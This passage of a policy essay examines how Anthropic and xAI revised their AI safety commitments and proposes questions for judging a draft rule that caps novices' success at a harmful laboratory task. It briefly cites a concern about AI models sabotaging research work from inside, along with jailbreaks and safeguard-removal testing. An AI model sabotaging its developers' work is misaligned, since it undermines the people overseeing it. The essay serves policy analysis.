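In its change log, Anthropic explains that it set the original threshold while still developing a better sense of the threats. It later concluded that the capabilities in question did not require ASL-3 protections. It also added a threshold for AI research, which it thought could lead to rapid and unpredictable progress. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic aimed to meet or nearly meet the ASL-3 security standard by the time a model reached the checkpoint.

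The comment's author disagreed, arguing that self-replication was already concerning and that Anthropic had replaced it with a far riskier capability as the threshold for mandatory stronger protections. The author also thought the new policy relied more on the company's judgment and less on test results. After a reply, the author withdrew the claim that the old policy had required Anthropic to specify its tests in advance.

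Anthropic's explanation is plausible, since a first attempt at a threshold may well be too low. The timing also supports it, because Anthropic's tests indicated that its models were still far enough from the thresholds. But the 2023 threshold would have required protections at a point where the 2024 policy required only preparation, so the requirement became looser.

Anthropic also made a smaller, less reassuring change to its testing schedule. Its first policy required tests every three months to catch improvements made after a model's initial training. Anthropic finished one round three days late and then extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. Stein-Perlman considered six months acceptable at the time but thought it would be too long once models became more dangerous and progress sped up.

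In March 2025, Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for the next safety level before reaching the current one. Two months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not published the detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4 that it had promised in 2023. Anthropic replied that its policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, and that it followed a set process, including board approval, when changing its commitments.

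### The May 2025 security change

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as "sophisticated insiders", so it no longer required Anthropic to stop such employees from stealing a model's weights.

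Anthropic called this a minor revision. In the change log, it argued that the biological threat it was concerned about involves many people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It also thought the few employees who could steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk. For AI research, it was more worried about models sabotaging its work from the inside, which doesn't require theft.

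Critics noted that Anthropic appeared to have lowered the requirement just before it had to meet it, which raised the possibility that its security had not met the old version. Outsiders couldn't tell whether this was so, and Anthropic may have complied through temporary measures. Critics also pointed out that hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account. If many employees had the relevant access, the exclusion could have weakened protection against ordinary criminal groups too. A stolen model might also spread widely or help a less careful developer speed up its research.

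Anthropic's argument is stronger for biological misuse than for AI research, where the weights could be very valuable to a competitor or a government. Even if both arguments were right, a company's reasons are hard to trust when it changes a requirement days before relying on the change. A rule could prevent this by applying any looser requirement only to models whose training begins after the change.

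Other AI developers also revise their commitments, and some document the changes less well than Anthropic does. Stelling and colleagues found that between February and August 2025, xAI removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced "would" with "may" in several places. xAI gave no clear justification for the changes.

A fixed threshold is therefore not enough if the company that has to meet it can also rewrite it. But it still has an important advantage over a moving baseline, because loosening it takes an amendment, and outsiders can compare the old and new versions and ask for reasons. When a competitor's release loosens a relative standard, there may be no new version to compare.

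Anthropic's promise to maintain or improve its protections against known chemical and biological weapons is close to a one-way rule, although the company could still change the policy. The risk may still rise, because an unchanged filter protects less well as attackers improve. Anthropic says it can't guarantee results against attackers who continually adapt.

Anthropic's promise about other protections is weaker. If it makes a lasting change to measures described in a risk report, it should make a strong attempt to ensure that the change doesn't "significantly" increase risk. Several changes could each meet this standard and still add up to a large increase. Comparing every change with the protections in place on a fixed date would close this gap.

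### Judging a draft rule

Someone reviewing a draft can find most of these problems by asking six questions. Suppose a regulator proposes this clause:

> A developer may release a new model if it raises novices' success rate in the standard laboratory task by no more than 5 percentage points over comparable models on the market.

1. **What quantity does the rule measure?** It measures success in a harmful task, which is a hazard. The clause doesn't specify whether safeguards are on or off, so a developer could test its own model with them on and a competitor's with them off.
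2. **What is the reference set?** It is "comparable models on the market", and the developer decides which models are comparable.
3. **Which statistic combines them?** The clause names none. Developers will probably use the highest success rate, because that gives them the most room.
4. **What is the margin?** It is 5 percentage points for each release, with no limit on the number of releases.
5. **Who may update the rule?** Any developer can raise the limit by releasing a more capable model.
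6. **What would make the rule stricter?** The limit would fall only if developers withdrew the most capable models, and published weights would prevent even that.

The answers show that the rule will loosen. A better version would limit what novices can do with the model after its safeguards have had a proper test, and would fix the baseline:

> Novices using a released model may have a success rate at most 13 percentage points above the 12% recorded for the best model available on 31 December 2023. This margin falls by 2 points each January from 2028 until it reaches 5 points. An independent tester measures success after spending 40 hours trying to defeat the safeguards with current methods. If the developer publishes the weights, the tester removes the safeguards. The regulator must review the limit every year and may lower it but not raise it.

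The table shows both versions over five yearly releases. At the start, the best available model gives novices a 30% success rate with its safeguards off. The draft limit is always 5 percentage points above the best earlier model's rate, assuming testers switch off the safeguards on both models.

| Release | Success with safeguards off | Draft limit | Draft result | Success in the new test | New limit | New result |
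|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 34% | 35% | Passes | 22% | 25% | Passes |
| 2028 | 38% | 39% | Passes | 24% | 23% | Fails |
| 2029 | 43% | 43% | Passes | 20% | 21% | Passes |
| 2030, open-weight | 47% | 48% | Passes | 47% | 19% | Fails |
| 2031 | 52% | 52% | Passes | 16% | 17% | Passes |

Every model passes the draft rule, whose limit rises from 35% to 52%. Under the rewritten clause, the limit falls from 25% to 17%. The clause still allows the most capable of the five models because that model has the strongest safeguards. The developer of the 2028 model could release it after modestly improving its safeguards. The developer of the 2030 model could offer it through a service the developer controls, if the model then passed the test.

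The rewritten clause would still work less well for a model from outside the regulator's reach. If a foreign developer published the 2030 model anyway, attackers who could run it would succeed 47% of the time, and holding other models to 19% would do less to stop them. The clause doesn't let the regulator raise the limit, so companies would have to persuade the legislature to raise it. They might have a good case for some models, but lawmakers would have to choose a new number and defend it. Under the draft, the limit would have risen automatically to 52% on the day of the foreign release.
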